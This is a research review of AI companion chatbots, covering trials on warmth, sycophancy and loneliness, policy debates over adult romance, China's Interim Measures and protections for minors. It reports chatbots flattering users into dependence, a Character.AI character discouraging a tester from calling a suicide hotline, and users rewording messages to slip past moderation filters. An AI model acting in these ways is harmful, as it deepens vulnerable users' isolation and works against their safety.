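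Warmth brought no measurable benefit to offset this. After a month, the difference in emotional health between people with warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. The difference in social health was also too small to distinguish from zero. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Their emotional health was about the same as that of a second group of 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once, while the politics group did better than both. The personal chats may therefore have taken the place of something more useful without doing damage. The comparison with the second group is weaker, though, because the researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random.

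Attachment and appeal peaked at a moderately warm setting, around +0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The median model released in 2025 scored about +0.28 on the same scale, and models had been getting warmer each year. Access to earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes, which is surprising given how hard long-term users work to preserve a companion's memory. A month with an assigned chatbot may be too short for a shared past to matter.

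Developers can also adjust how much a companion agrees with the user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people. Sycophantic AI, which frequently affirms whatever the user thinks, gave people the kind of support they usually associate with close friends and family. At the end of a three-week experiment, they were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. Most people offered a choice of styles still preferred the sycophantic one, because it made them feel most understood. A company that followed users' preferences would therefore choose the style that harmed their social lives in this way.

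### A trial that took AI away

In the newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services.

People in the two-week group became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16. Mood and time spent working did not change significantly. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT.

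About 84% of the trial's participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of conversation topics. The trial therefore can't show what would happen if someone gave up an AI partner, which may be their main source of comfort. It does suggest that an assistant can replace human contact without playing a social role, just by making it unnecessary to ask other people for help.

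This result warrants some caution because participants knew which group they were in and were all people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Dropout was also uneven, at about 26% in the one-day group and 14% in the two-week group. The researchers adjusted for this, but if the people who left differed in ways nobody measured, those differences could explain part of an effect as small as 0.10.

### Why heavy users look worse off

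The findings outside the randomised comparisons are more worrying. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so someone who went through a breakup in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more and also end the month lonelier, even if the chatbot had no effect.

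A survey can find that companion users are lonelier than other people even when the companion has helped some of them and harmed nobody. Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of a group of 2,000 people are lonely, and that 30% of the lonely people and 10% of the others start using a companion. Of the 400 users, 300 (75%) are lonely, compared with 700 (44%) of the 1,600 non-users. If the companion then makes 100 of the lonely users no longer lonely, 200 users (50%) are still lonely, which is a higher share than the 44% among non-users.

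*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users. Those with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to use it mainly for companionship, and people who used it that way reported lower wellbeing. The link was stronger among those who used it intensively or confided a great deal. But more intensive use overall went with higher wellbeing, so hours of use alone would have been a misleading warning sign. Stanford's article about the study is headlined *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which goes further than a single survey can support. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) also found that heavier users had smaller social networks, and acknowledges that either could have caused the other.

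For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI surveyed 1,743 very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and 2,333 randomly selected voice users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The survey was an optional pop-up on the website, so those who answered may not be typical. The researchers also ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. An average across all users could easily miss effects on that group.

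Following users over time helps show whether a companion harms them, but it doesn't rule out other causes. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Replika users' Reddit posts with those of comparison groups. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The university calls this one of the first causal studies of its kind. Yet the 18 users the team interviewed often said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or a breakup. Any of these could lead someone both to start using the app and to write darker posts, and a comparison group only rules this out if its members had been through something similar.

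For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), the psychologists Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. This let them test whether chatbot use predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts chatbot use, and they found some support for both. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots felt more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution. Their results fit a vicious circle, but the evidence for it depends on one survey question.

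*Living with AI Companions* followed heavier users over a similar period. It began with 1,182 people on Character.AI and reached 439 of them about a year later. How much someone used chatbots at the start did not directly predict later wellbeing. People who were still heavily engaged a year later reported lower wellbeing, and in the statistical model, less time spent with other people accounted for most of the link. Using chatbots one standard deviation more intensively was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time in person, and that reduction accounted for a drop in wellbeing of about 0.02.

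That is a tiny effect and may not be an effect at all. The researchers measured time spent with people in person only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use and wellbeing, so the data can't show which came first. Someone who had become depressed might stop going out, feel worse and chat more. About 63% of the original participants had also dropped out by then, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform.

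We also can't learn much about rare disasters from a study of this size. Pang and colleagues mention a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of escalating dependence on a chatbot. If a trial followed 2,000 people and none had such a crisis, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 700, or around 30,000 people among 20 million users. Estimating the rate requires companies' reports of serious incidents as well as trials.

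### What interviews add

Pang and colleagues propose that the mixture of good and bad results comes from an "AI Amplifier Effect", in which the AI intensifies the emotional state that the user brings to it. They base this on over 62 hours of interviews with 30 participants from a Chinese-language online community for AI romance. Unlike a human partner, an AI partner rarely gets tired, disagrees or changes the subject, so a user who is regaining confidence may gain more of it, while one who is withdrawing may withdraw further.

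This would explain why trials find average effects near zero, since opposite effects would cancel out. But the idea is easy to fit to any outcome afterwards, because one can always say that a person who did badly must have started badly. A proper test would first record how people are doing, then assign them to a companion or something else, and check whether the gap between those who started well and those who started badly widened.

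Fang and colleagues' data provide early, rough evidence, and it is mixed. People who were very lonely at the start of the month tended to be less lonely by the end, which is the opposite of amplification, although extreme scores often move towards the average when measured again. But among people who already socialised little, personal conversations with the chatbot were associated with even less socialising. Neither result comes from people in love with a chatbot. Pang and colleagues interviewed such people, but only those still in the relationship, so the sample excluded anyone who had left unhappy.

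Lai and Cheon (2026), in *Fast-food Intimacy*, found a kind of harm that questionnaires about loneliness or dependence would miss. They studied "With-you", an AI boyfriend inside Soul, a Chinese app for meeting strangers and dating. They interviewed 16 users, mostly women, and analysed the character's scripted posts. Lai also kept a diary of her own use. The women liked having someone available at any hour who wouldn't judge them. But With-you used pet names from the first or second exchange and quickly confessed his love, which many of them found inappropriate and fake. They expected a relationship to develop gradually.

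He also forgot things, and the app's moderation made some subjects risky to raise. The women had to remind him of earlier conversations, reword messages to get past the filters and keep lowering their expectations. Lai and Cheon call this "repair work". Users can end up looking after a companion that was supposed to require nothing of them. Lai and Cheon's suggestions include letting users set the pace of intimacy and control what the AI remembers.

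### Where researchers and clinicians stand

*AI Companions* (Hancock, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a September report from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, is the nearest thing to a joint position. It grew out of a November 2025 workshop, co-organised by Anthropic, that brought together academics, civil society groups and staff from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI. The report treats companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category", so a general-purpose assistant carries the same risks as a dedicated app. It also holds that companions should give people practice for human relationships rather than replace those relationships.

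The report calls it an open question whether companions do more good than harm overall. Workshop participants disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a companion should foster and about when protecting adults becomes paternalism. The workshop took place before most of the 2026 trials, but those haven't settled the question. A Virginia legislative agency reached a similar view of the research in its *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, which found little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, but growing evidence that chatbot use is associated with such harm.

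Clinicians differ partly because they look at different things. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford Medicine, worked with Common Sense Media to assess the risks of companions for adolescents. Her team easily got the chatbots to talk about sex, self-harm, drug use and violence towards others, according to Stanford (2025). That is good evidence that a product can do something dangerous, but it doesn't show how often users come to harm. Grohol, who starts from patients' unmet needs, sees a benefit for some lonely people. Both positions can be right, and a company can fix the failures that Vasan's team found before anyone proves whether companionship is good or bad on average.

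Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on both the texting trial and the year-long survey, compares chatbots to potato chips in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She says a starving person with nothing else should eat the chips, but chips shouldn't replace proper food. She also says that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people, and calls the question urgent. The comparison matters most for these people because they may not have human company available to them.

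### Signs that it is going well or badly

The signs below come from studies of groups, so a single sign proves little about one person. They are most useful for tracking change, whether a developer asks users about them every few weeks or users check for themselves.

Signs that the relationship is going well:

- The user sees other people as much as before, or more. Contact with people reduced loneliness in the texting trial, and time in person accounted for most of the link with lower wellbeing in *Living with AI Companions*.
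- Conversations with the AI lead to conversations with people. In an experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to go on and have it.
- The user enjoys the companion without missing it much. About 14% of Kirk and colleagues' participants came to like the AI more without becoming more distressed at parting.
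- The user feels better days later, and not only when a chat ends. Mood improved after chats in several trials in which loneliness did not.
- The user keeps up with treatment. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her AI partner's nudges had made her take her medication much more reliably. This is one person's account.

Signs that it is going badly:

- The user wants the companion more but enjoys it less. Warm models made this more common in a randomised trial, which makes it the best-supported warning sign here.
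- Friends and family have started to seem disappointing by comparison. Three weeks of sycophantic AI had this effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment.
- The user has stopped medication or therapy because the companion seems to be enough. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study did both, and the researchers describe it as his companion helping him to rely less on medication. His own satisfaction can't show that stopping was safe, so this sign calls for a clinician even if the user is happy.
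- The user is confiding more and more in the companion and has few other people to confide in. This pattern went with lower wellbeing among Character.AI users, but the survey can't show which caused which.
- Keeping the relationship going has become a chore. The women who used With-you described this, and it may be a reason to fix the product's memory or moderation before worrying about the user.
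- Use is climbing steeply. Heavy use went with loneliness and dependence in Fang and colleagues' trial, but it is the weakest sign on the list, because a bad month can cause both. It is a reason to ask how the user is doing.

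## Deciding whether adults may have a romantic relationship with it

Most of the trials described above tested friendly chatbots or general assistants rather than AI lovers, so they can't settle whether adults should be able to have a romance with an AI. Companies and governments have had to decide anyway. They have roughly four options: leave the choice to adults, allow romance with safeguards that increase with the risk, have the AI be warm but decline to be a partner, or avoid building AI that seems to be a person.

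Whether to allow romance and whether to allow sexual content are separate decisions, though public debate tends to merge them. A company that forbids erotica still has to decide whether to allow romance. A companion can tell someone it loves them without ever describing sex, and a user can ask for an erotic story from a chatbot they feel nothing for. In the Reddit posts that Fabes analysed, romance was far more common than sexual content.

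### Four policies and the case for each

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known case for leaving the matter to adults. On October 14, 2025, he announced that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" under a principle to "treat adult users like adults" (Axios, *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, 2025). ChatGPT would also act like a friend, "but only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing" (PinkNews, *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss*, 2025). After a day of criticism, he wrote that erotica was "just one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults" (quoted in The Daily Beast). He added that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its approach to the age limits on R-rated films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025).

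Companion apps that sell romance follow the same policy in practice, as does Elon Musk's xAI with Grok's companion characters. When Fortune asked xAI about criticism of erotic chatbots, the company replied "Legacy Media Lies" (Rogelberg (2025), in *After Microsoft invested $13 billion into OpenAI*).

Users who defend their relationships talk less about freedom than about what the relationship gives them, such as company, the feeling of being wanted, or the confidence to wait for a better human partner. Accounts like Vera's make it harder to assume that these users don't know their own interests, though they can't show that romance with an AI is good for people on average.

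A more cautious policy allows romance but adds protection as the signs of harm increase. Altman's plan partly did this, since he said OpenAI would treat people in a mental health crisis "very differently from users who are not" (Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* (2025)). The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (董 and 汪, 2026) want the law to go further. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, they argue that China's new rules use too crude a test of who is vulnerable, and that regulators should also consider a user's mental state and require a risk assessment in advance.

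Graded safeguards are appealing because the wellbeing results show small average effects but early signs of dependence in a minority of people. Any single rule will be too strict for most users or too lax for a few. With graded safeguards, someone who spends twenty minutes a day with an AI boyfriend might not notice any restrictions. Someone who had stopped seeing friends would be asked about it, and someone suicidal would get help reaching a person.

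The company has to tell these users apart, which is difficult. Long hours of use are a weak sign, and looking for better ones means analysing some of the most private conversations people have. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* says that "one person's harmless comfort is another's dependency", even though it argues for more regulation.

Microsoft comes closest to the policy of offering warmth but declining the partner role. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, expects people to have "deep and meaningful lasting relationships with our personal AI companions" (Big Technology's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman*). But Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI boss Mustafa Suleyman says "we will never build a sex robot"* reports that he has ruled out anything sexual. He told a conference in October 2025 that erotica is "just not a service we're going to provide"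 and that other companies would build it, according to Rogelberg.

Those statements cover sex but not what Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, should do when a user falls in love with it. A complete policy would have the AI stay affectionate while telling the user that it won't be their partner. The user would keep its company and sympathy without being led to expect a commitment that an AI can't make. This distinction is hard to maintain, though, because an AI friend that keeps the user company every night, remembers everything and uses a pet name may effectively be a partner already. A refusal after a year of this could also hurt far more than one in the first week.

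Suleyman is also the leading advocate of not building AI that seems to be a person. *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (Suleyman, 2025) describes a system that would imitate consciousness so well that its claims to have experiences would sound like a person's. He argued that companies could build one within two or three years by combining fluent language, an empathetic personality, long memory, a sense of self and apparent desires. He sees no evidence that today's models are conscious, but he fears that many people will believe they are, become dependent on them and campaign for their rights. He thinks this would divide society and distract it from the welfare of people and animals.

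His remedy is "personality without personhood". The AI would present itself only as an AI and wouldn't claim to suffer or to have feelings such as jealousy or shame. Developers would build in moments that break the illusion that it is a person. He doesn't discuss romance at length, but his policy would also rule out most AI partners, because an AI that may not claim feelings can't sincerely tell anyone that it loves them.

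Suleyman calls the essay "highly speculative", and parts of it are in tension. He says that memory and autonomy will make these systems useful, and he wants to build a supportive companion himself. He also says that seemingly conscious AI won't arise by accident. Rossi, quoted in an article by IBM, replies that developers may add natural language, memory and empathy separately because each is useful, then find that together they give the impression of a person. If she's right, a company could adopt Suleyman's policy in good faith and still release a product that users fall in love with.

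### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI tried for about five months to put adult choice into practice. In August 2025 Altman had told the video journalist Cleo Abram that he was proud of the company for resisting things that would "juice growth or revenue", and gave a "sex bot avatar" as an example. In October he promised erotica by December. The businessman Mark Cuban predicted that parents would move their children to other chatbots because they wouldn't trust the age checks. He also said nobody yet knew how addictive these models could be, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

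On the day of Altman's announcement, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a panel of outside advisers. OpenAI briefed the panel on adult mode in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They expected some users to become unhealthily dependent and minors to get access. One adviser said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing people who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT.

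OpenAI kept working on the feature. It planned to allow erotic text but no explicit images, audio or video, and a spokesperson described the content as smut rather than pornography (Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*). The company had missed its December date, and in early March it postponed the launch again, saying it had higher priorities.

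Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) sets out the reported reasons:

- OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to reverse this reliably. When they trained on sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out.
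- The company estimated users' ages from their behaviour instead of checking identity documents, and the estimates were often wrong.
- Some employees couldn't see how the feature served OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity.
- Some investors thought that it risked the company's reputation for a "relatively small upside".

The Next Web reports that OpenAI's system misjudged users' ages about 10% of the time overall, while Engadget reports that at one point it classified 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT every week, so at that rate it would have classified about 12 million of them as adults. OpenAI said that the system performed to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

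OpenAI itself gave a different reason, saying it wanted to do "long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments" before deciding. When AFP asked for more for *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), the company had nothing to add. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

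Other companies should be careful about what they infer from OpenAI's decision to shelve adult mode. Most of the reported reasons concern illegal content, children or OpenAI's reputation, and a company could accept all of those and still think adults are entitled to an AI partner. Only the advisers' worry about dependence applies directly to a romance between an adult and a chatbot, and it applies whether or not the conversation is explicit. Shelving adult mode did not address that worry, since people were already in love with ChatGPT before Altman announced the feature. The research OpenAI promised would be more useful if it separated the effects of romance from those of sexual content, for example by comparing people who get romance, sexual content, both or neither.

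### China's Interim Measures

China has gone furthest in regulating the attachment itself. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures for anthropomorphic AI services on April 10, 2026, effective July 15. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft as a marked expansion of Chinese AI governance, which had at first focused on how AI would affect existing controls on online content.

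The Measures cover services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, and provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants, teaching tools and similar services, unless these involve such interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the Measures probably don't apply to providers based abroad.

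Article 14 of the Measures forbids providers to offer minors virtual partners, virtual relatives or other virtual intimate relationships. The full translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) contains no such ban for adults, although some press accounts say the Measures ban AI romance outright. The Measures even encourage companionship services for elderly people.

China's rules still limit companions for adults. Article 8 bars pornographic content for everyone, psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests, and pandering to users in ways that make them dependent. Under Article 10, a provider may not make it a goal of the service to replace social life, control users' psychology or induce addiction. So a Chinese company may offer a 30-year-old an AI boyfriend who says he loves her, but it may not let him describe sex with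 her or design him to keep her away from her friends.

Translations of Article 8, the rule on dependence, differ in a conjunction that affects how strict it is. In City-Yuwa's and Latham & Watkins' versions, the article describes excessive catering that induces emotional dependence or addiction *and* damages the user's real relationships. The English version in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) has "or" instead. If a violation requires all of these elements, a company could defend a companion that users depend on heavily by showing that those users still see their families. If any one is enough, flattery alone might break the rule.

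The Measures also set duties that apply while someone is using the service:

- The provider must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and remind them prominently if they show signs of overdependence.
- After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind them to watch the time.
- If a user is clearly in danger of suicide or self-harm, it must step in and contact their guardian or emergency contact.
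- It may not train models on sensitive personal information from conversations without the user's separate consent, unless another law allows it.

A provider must file a safety assessment before launch, after a major technical change, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. App stores must check for this assessment before listing an app. Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, which is trivial for a large company, but regulators can also order a service to suspend new registrations or stop operating.

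For adults, then, China has adopted a form of graded safeguards. Just Security points out that the safety assessment has no category for emotional dependence, which the rule is meant to prevent, and captures it only indirectly through figures such as time spent. The Measures also don't clearly define continuing emotional interaction. China's largest AI apps responded to the deadline by closing their user-made personas, so some adults lost partners that the Measures don't forbid. ByteDance, which owns one of those apps, sent its users to Maoxiang, its app built around chatting with personas, which it could hardly have done if adult companionship were illegal.

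American law has no equivalent for adults. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin 辛, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. Xin describes an American approach in which users decide how far an artificial intimacy goes and bear the consequences, and the law intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese regulators start from the user's vulnerability and seek to protect the user's other relationships.

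### The arguments about romance itself

The argument from autonomy works better against governments than against companies. A law against AI romance would stop adults from doing something private that mostly affects themselves. When OpenAI declines to write erotica, they can still look elsewhere, and no company has to offer every possible product. Altman's remark about the moral police is therefore an objection to a ban, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to sell erotica. A company comes closer to interfering with users' lives when it removes a partner they already have.

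Critics reply that users don't choose these relationships as freely as they choose a film. Many began them unintentionally while using the AI for ordinary tasks, and some people in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to want the AI more while liking it less. The AI also adapts to each user, which a film doesn't. But people fall in love with one another unintentionally too, and nobody thinks this makes a marriage invalid. The better conclusion is that adults should have the option, know what they are dealing with and be able to stop. A company that makes stopping difficult can't defend itself by saying that its users chose freely.

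Deception is a more serious worry, because "I love you" from an AI is false if, as most researchers assume, the model feels nothing. Users commonly answer, usually correctly, that they know it's software, and nobody accuses an actor of lying on stage. Yet more than a third of companion users in the Elon survey thought that AI cares about them, and a few of Chen and Hiniker's participants spoke as if their companion might one day leave the digital world. Even someone who knows that a companion is a program can make plans based on what it says.

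This argument applies more to particular statements than to romance itself. An affectionate line misleads few people when both sides treat it as part of a story. A user is more likely to be misled if they step out of the story to ask whether the AI really suffers when they log off and it says yes. Suleyman's rule against claiming feelings would clearly forbid that answer. His essay doesn't discuss fiction, but his worry that people will believe a convincing illusion could extend to it. A trial that varied only whether the companion claims real feelings could test how much those claims affect users' belief that it has them.

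A relationship can lack something important and still be worth having. Some people object to AI romance because it is one-sided. Much of the value of being loved comes from the fact that a partner could have chosen someone else, but the AI had no such choice, and it has no needs that the user must learn to meet. Still, people stay attached to a dead spouse or to a character in a novel, and for someone with no prospect of a human partner, the realistic alternative may be no partner at all. The therapist quoted in the headline of TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* makes a modest version of this point.

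A practical version of the objection is that people who get used to a partner without needs will lose patience with partners who have them. The finding that flattering AI left people less satisfied with their real interactions supports this, though some users say they gained social skills. Giving the companion needs, so that it sulks or asks for comfort, would do more damage than the one-sidedness it is meant to fix. The relationship would seem more mutual, but the user would be left feeling guilty about a program.

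The commercial objection is that a company earns more from a user who is in love. Axios noted that erotica could help OpenAI sell subscriptions, and in *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan accused AI companies of putting profit before children's lives. We don't usually mind that publishers of romance novels also profit from people's longing, but a novel ends, and its publisher can't rewrite the hero overnight to make a particular reader buy the sequel.

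OpenAI had the opposite financial incentive, because its investors saw little to gain and a valuable reputation to lose. That is limited reassurance. The Next Web notes that smaller companies under less scrutiny already serve the market for adult AI content, and these companies have no business customers who might be embarrassed by it. The incentive to exploit attachment is therefore likely to be strongest at companies that depend on it for most of their income, which is a reason to look at how a companion makes money before looking at how explicit it is. A flat subscription rewards the company for keeping a user, but charging for each affectionate message would be worse, because it would reward the company for making the user need more of them.

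Displacement is the only argument here that concerns possible harm to people other than the user. If enough adults preferred AI partners, those looking for a human partner would have fewer people to meet, and some married users might give a chatbot attention they would otherwise give their spouse. China's rule against aiming to replace social life responds to this concern. But many users have no human partner to displace, some use the AI alongside a spouse, and people are entitled to stay single for any reason.

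The number of adults who have these relationships also matters, but the figures conflict. Nearly one in three of 1,012 US adults told Vantage Point Counseling Services that they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. The Elon survey implies that only about 2% of American adults online had had even one romantic chat in the previous six months. The first survey asked about a whole lifetime, but that can hardly explain a fifteenfold difference for such a new technology, and the Elon survey is larger and more consistent with other findings. If the share is about 2%, AI partners are unlikely to have changed anyone else's chances of meeting someone. But a low share doesn't help a person whose spouse has replaced them with an AI, and it would be less reassuring if it kept growing.

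### What a developer can choose

These arguments mostly identify wrong ways to offer romance between an adult and an AI. None of them shows that such romance is wrong in itself, so the decision depends largely on whether a company can avoid those ways in practice.

| Choice for adults | What speaks for it | What the company must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Romance with explicit content | It respects what some adults plainly want | Keep minors out reliably and block illegal scenes |
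| Romance without explicit content, with graded safeguards | Most users lose little, and those at risk get help | Notice dependence without abusing access to private chats |
| Warmth without the partner role | Users keep the company and support | Recognise a gradual romance early and decline it kindly |
| No claims of feeling at all | Fewer people are misled about what the AI is | Stay helpful to lonely users without seeming cold |

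For a dedicated companion app whose adult users come looking for a partner, allowing romance with graded safeguards is the best-supported option. Refusing them would probably send many to a less careful competitor. The company should add explicit content only after it has solved the problems that OpenAI failed to solve, and it should be willing to lose revenue when a user starts to do badly. Otherwise, its safeguards will tend to go no further than reminders that users learn to dismiss.

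For a general-purpose assistant, by contrast, the more sensible default is to be warm but decline the role of partner. Most people use it for something other than romance, and someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet didn't ask for a product that might make romantic advances. Many of its users are also teenagers, and its maker often can't tell which ones. The maker could still allow love stories and fictional role-play, which don't require the assistant to become anyone's partner.

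Relaxing a strict policy later disappoints few people, but withdrawing romance after offering it, as Replika did when its companions stopped returning users' advances, takes away a relationship that some users will have built their evenings around. While the long-term effects remain unknown, a company therefore has reason to start with less intimacy than it thinks it could defend. A company whose users are already in love has to weigh the harm of continuing against the harm of taking the partner away instead.

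## Keeping minors out of romantic and sexual roles

People who disagree about AI partners for adults mostly agree that an AI shouldn't play a child's boyfriend or girlfriend. Altman offered erotica only to verified adults, and China lets adults have virtual partners but forbids them for minors. Hardly anyone thinks respecting autonomy means letting a 14-year-old have a sexual relationship with a company's product. Teenagers are also still learning how to treat a partner, and an AI that never refuses anything could teach them badly.

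This agreement is based more on caution than on data. The trials described earlier recruited adults or university students, and no ethics board would let researchers assign 14-year-olds to an AI romantic partner. The American Psychological Association asks developers to be more protective of younger users, but its chief executive, Arthur Evans, also says in a statement printed in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) that adolescents might benefit from AI tools if they balance them with human contact. That leaves open whether teenagers should be allowed to have an AI friend, which is the main point of disagreement.

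### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III killed himself in February 2024, aged 14, after months of intimate conversations with characters on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and its backer Google. She argued that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and caused his death, according to Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns to regulate technology companies, also cites Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at 16. His parents have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, which he used as a confidant rather than a partner. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, describes Juliana, a girl who began using chatbots at 13 and killed herself within a year. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, saying ChatGPT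 had hurt children and deceived adults.

A lawsuit gives one side's account, and we can't learn from these cases how often chatbots cause a death. The products' failures are easier to establish. After Garcia sued, Dupré and colleagues at the news site Futurism found many Character.AI characters devoted to suicide, although the company called the service safe for users aged 13 and over. When a tester wanted to seek human help, one character responded as if offended and argued against calling a hotline.

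### What the companies changed

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat, romantic or not, for users under 18 by November 25. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with characters, according to Fortune (2025). The company also promised a new age-assurance system. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the service, describes the company's enforcement as weak because people can easily sign up with a false age, and reports anecdotally that young people still get in.

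OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT but restricted how the model behaves with them. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, that rule out romantic role-play with teenagers even as fiction. Without that clause, a user could get around the ban by calling the relationship a story, and after a month of nightly role-play, a fictional relationship with an AI is hard to distinguish from a real one. A sensible rule would still let the AI help a 16-year-old write about two invented characters in love, which is different from role-playing a romance with the user.

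OpenAI's public descriptions are milder. In its announcement, OpenAI refers to "extra care" with romantic or sexualised role-play, and its help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the teen version "may reduce" such role-play. OpenAI also says in the announcement that the principles describe intended behaviour, so anyone judging the product should test it from a teenager's account, over a long conversation, before relying on the written rule.

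In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed that passage and said it would train its AI to avoid such conversations with teenagers. In January 2026 it announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls.

### A ban on all companions, or only on some roles

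The GUARD Act, a bill that the Republican U.S. senator Josh Hawley introduced with nineteen cosponsors from both parties, would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. The amended text defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction in either of two ways. It may show lasting affection or engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or it may have a lasting persona and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. The ban would therefore cover platonic companions as well as romantic ones. Companies would face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. It would also be a crime for companies to knowingly or recklessly offer chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct or urge them to kill themselves.

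The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). In late June it was still waiting for a vote of the full Senate. In November, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) described an effort to pass child-safety measures as part of the annual defence bill. Those measures would help victims of abuse sue online platforms, and the article doesn't mention the GUARD Act. If Congress doesn't pass the GUARD Act before its term ends in early January 2027, senators will have to introduce it again.

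Other federal proposals are narrower. The House passed the KIDS Act package 267 to 117, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Its chatbot rules would require companies to tell minors that they are talking to an AI, offer a suicide hotline when needed, and have policies on matters such as sexual exploitation, according to the Congressional Research Service. Senators Kim and Husted have proposed banning romantic interactions with children and requiring safeguards for parents, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

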